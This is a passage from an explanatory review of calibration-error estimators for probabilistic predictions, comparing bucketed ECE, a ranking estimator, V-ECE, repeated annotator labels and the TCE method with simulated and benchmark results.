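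The paper compared the ranking estimate with estimates using 10, n^(1/3), √n and n/20 buckets on simulated forecasters. The forecasters' true frequencies followed a smooth curve, a line with ten narrow spikes, or a wave that oscillated faster along the probability scale. Over 100 repetitions, the ranking estimate was on average closest to the true calibration error. Using ten buckets missed much of the error on the rapidly changing curves, and using n/20 buckets overestimated it at every sample size. The estimates with √n and n^(1/3) buckets eventually became accurate but needed far more data for the more complicated curves.

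Tests on four existing models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative gave similar results. The researchers drew samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews from a set of 50,000. The ranking estimates were close to the reference value for all four models, while the ten-bucket estimates were close for two. The reference value was itself a noise-corrected bucketed estimate from all 50,000 reviews, because the true value is unknown.

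These tests favour the ranking estimator in two ways. The bucketed estimates were not corrected for noise, and a correction would remove most of the overestimate with n/20 buckets. The plotted results are also averages over 100 samples, which show bias but largely hide the noise in any one estimate, and an evaluator normally has only one sample.

### Testing a correction on separate data

V-ECE, also from 2026, measures how much a correction to the predictions would help on new data. The evaluator divides the predictions and outcomes into five parts, fits a recalibration function to four of them, and applies it to the fifth. Each part takes a turn as the one left out. For the usual absolute error, the estimate is the average of

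sign(g(p) − p) · (y − p)

where g(p) is the corrected prediction. The sign is +1 if the correction raises the prediction and −1 if it lowers it.

Suppose the prediction is 17.1 percent and the real chance is 22 percent. If the correction raises the prediction, an event contributes 0.829 and a non-event contributes −0.171, so the expected contribution is 0.22 × 0.829 − 0.78 × 0.171 = 0.049. This equals the gap between the real chance and the prediction, whether the corrected value is 18 percent or 60 percent. If the correction lowers the prediction, the expected contribution is −0.049.

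On average, then, the estimate cannot exceed the true calibration error, and it falls short only where the correction goes in the wrong direction. The usual ECE uses the same calculation, except that each bucket's own outcomes determine its direction, which causes its upward bias. (V-ECE replaces a negative final estimate with zero, which brings back a little upward bias for well calibrated forecasters.)

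The method pools predictions through a recalibration function, which the user must choose. The lower bound requires independent cases but no assumption about smoothness. If the function misses the pattern of errors, the estimate is too low. The recommended function starts with temperature scaling and adds up to 100 small decision trees. It takes about 1.6 seconds per 1,000 predictions. The same calculation can report overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

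To test the estimators against a known error, the researchers took the real predictions of 176 yes-or-no classifiers, eight for each of 22 datasets. They fitted a separate model to real outcomes, treated its probabilities as the true ones, and drew new outcomes from them three times. The median true error was 0.012. In the table, each estimator's total error is the sum of its misses divided by the sum of the true errors. The last column shows how well each estimator ranked the eight classifiers for a dataset, with 1 for a perfect ranking.

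| Estimate of the absolute error | Median estimate / true error | Too high | Total error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-ECE | 0.84 | 27% | 22% | 0.66 |
| 15 equal-count buckets | 1.21 | 75% | 28% | 0.71 |
| 15 equal-width buckets | 1.33 | 88% | 34% | 0.79 |
| Isotonic regression | 1.40 | 93% | 34% | 0.79 |
| Smooth ECE | 1.43 | 87% | 37% | 0.78 |
| Kernel smoothing | 2.20 | 97% | 88% | 0.59 |

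V-ECE came closest to the true values in this comparison, but equal-count buckets were more accurate than three of the methods meant to replace buckets. Kernel smoothing did worst. Its width came from a rule that fits the distribution of the predictions without using the outcomes, so the width may have been too narrow to average out the noise.

Equal-width buckets tied with isotonic regression for the best ranking. They picked the best calibrated of the eight classifiers 59 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for V-ECE and 12.5 percent for guessing. An overestimate that affects all the classifiers similarly doesn't change their order. Roelofs and colleagues found that such biases don't always cancel, but here they apparently cancelled well enough for equal-width buckets to match isotonic regression.

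According to the paper's text, V-ECE estimated the squared error significantly more accurately than noise-corrected buckets did, but the detailed results show no significant difference and a total error of 25 percent for both. The median V-ECE estimate was about half the true squared error, while the median for the corrected buckets was 97 percent of it. The CORP miscalibration part was typically more than four times too high, because isotonic regression fit noise in classifiers that were already well calibrated.

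V-ECE had a clearer advantage on 168 classifiers with 3 to 26 possible labels, where the only established competitor was kernel smoothing. All the classifiers in the benchmark worked on tables of data, so the results are not direct evidence about language models.

### Several labels for one item

Another way to avoid buckets is to collect more outcomes for each prediction. *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2024) considers this for language tasks in which people judge a text. If a model gives a 60 percent chance that a reader will find a comment rude, and seven of ten readers do, the evaluator can compare 60 percent with 70 percent for that comment without grouping it with others.

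Even with ten labels, the frequency for one comment has noise of about 15 percentage points. But two labels per item are enough to estimate the average squared error over many items, provided they come from independently chosen readers, because the product formula behind the ranking estimator then holds exactly. Both labels concern the same item and prediction, so the evaluator does not have to assume anything about neighbouring predictions.

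Comparing predictions with repeated labels is also a stricter test than calibration, because it reveals errors on individual comments even when those errors cancel out across a group with the same predicted probability.

Jiang and colleagues also examine asking each annotator for a number instead of a yes or no, and find this considerably more cost-effective. The evaluator must then trust that the annotators' numbers are well calibrated, which is a substantial assumption because people strongly prefer round numbers.

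Neither approach works for an event that happens once. Ten people who check whether it rained in Niamey on a given day should all give the same answer, so the observed frequency is still 0 or 1. The same applies to the result of an election, or to whether a model answered an arithmetic problem correctly. Any disagreement among annotators would reflect their mistakes, not the chance of the event. Repeated labels help only when the prediction is about how people's judgements vary.

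### Replacing buckets or keeping them

The strongest practical argument for replacing buckets is that their boundaries are arbitrary and can change the result. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* warns that an analyst can "fudge results" through the choice of buckets, deliberately or not, which matters if a regulator wants one standard for everyone. Analysts with the same data will get the same answer from isotonic regression, the running total or the ranking estimator if they handle ties the same way. With kernel smoothing, the answer can still depend on the width each analyst chooses, and V-ECE gives identical results only if analysts also use the same recalibration function and the same random split of the data.

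An evaluator can also keep buckets but let an algorithm choose them. *TCE* (Matsubara, Tax and colleagues, 2023) sets the boundaries to minimise the estimated error of the observed frequencies, with limits on how few or how many predictions a bucket may hold. It then tests each prediction against the outcomes in its bucket and reports the percentage that differ significantly. In the running example of nine events in 40 predictions, none of the predictions between 15 and 20 percent would differ significantly, so the score would be zero.

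The upper limit on bucket size matters for this test. Suppose a calibrated forecaster makes 4,000 predictions, spread evenly between 15 and 20 percent, and they all fall in one bucket. The observed frequency would be close to 17.5 percent, and about half the predictions would be far enough from it to fail the test, although all of them are right. The user must therefore choose the size limits and the significance level. The score also depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the errors.

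Ordinary buckets are easier to explain. Anyone can check by hand that nine of 40 events happened when the average prediction was 17.4 percent, while reading miscalibration from the slope of a running total takes practice. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* recommends the cumulative approach as standard but acknowledges that it is still unconventional. Most published calibration scores for neural networks also use buckets, so an evaluator who abandons buckets can compare a new model with old results only if the old predictions are available.

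Fixed buckets also require few assumptions if the evaluator uses them only to estimate the average frequency within each range. A bucket's observed frequency is an unbiased estimate of that average whether the real frequencies in the range rise, fall or oscillate. The evaluator needs more assumptions to estimate the frequency for a prediction of exactly 17.12 percent, but the other methods need them for that too.
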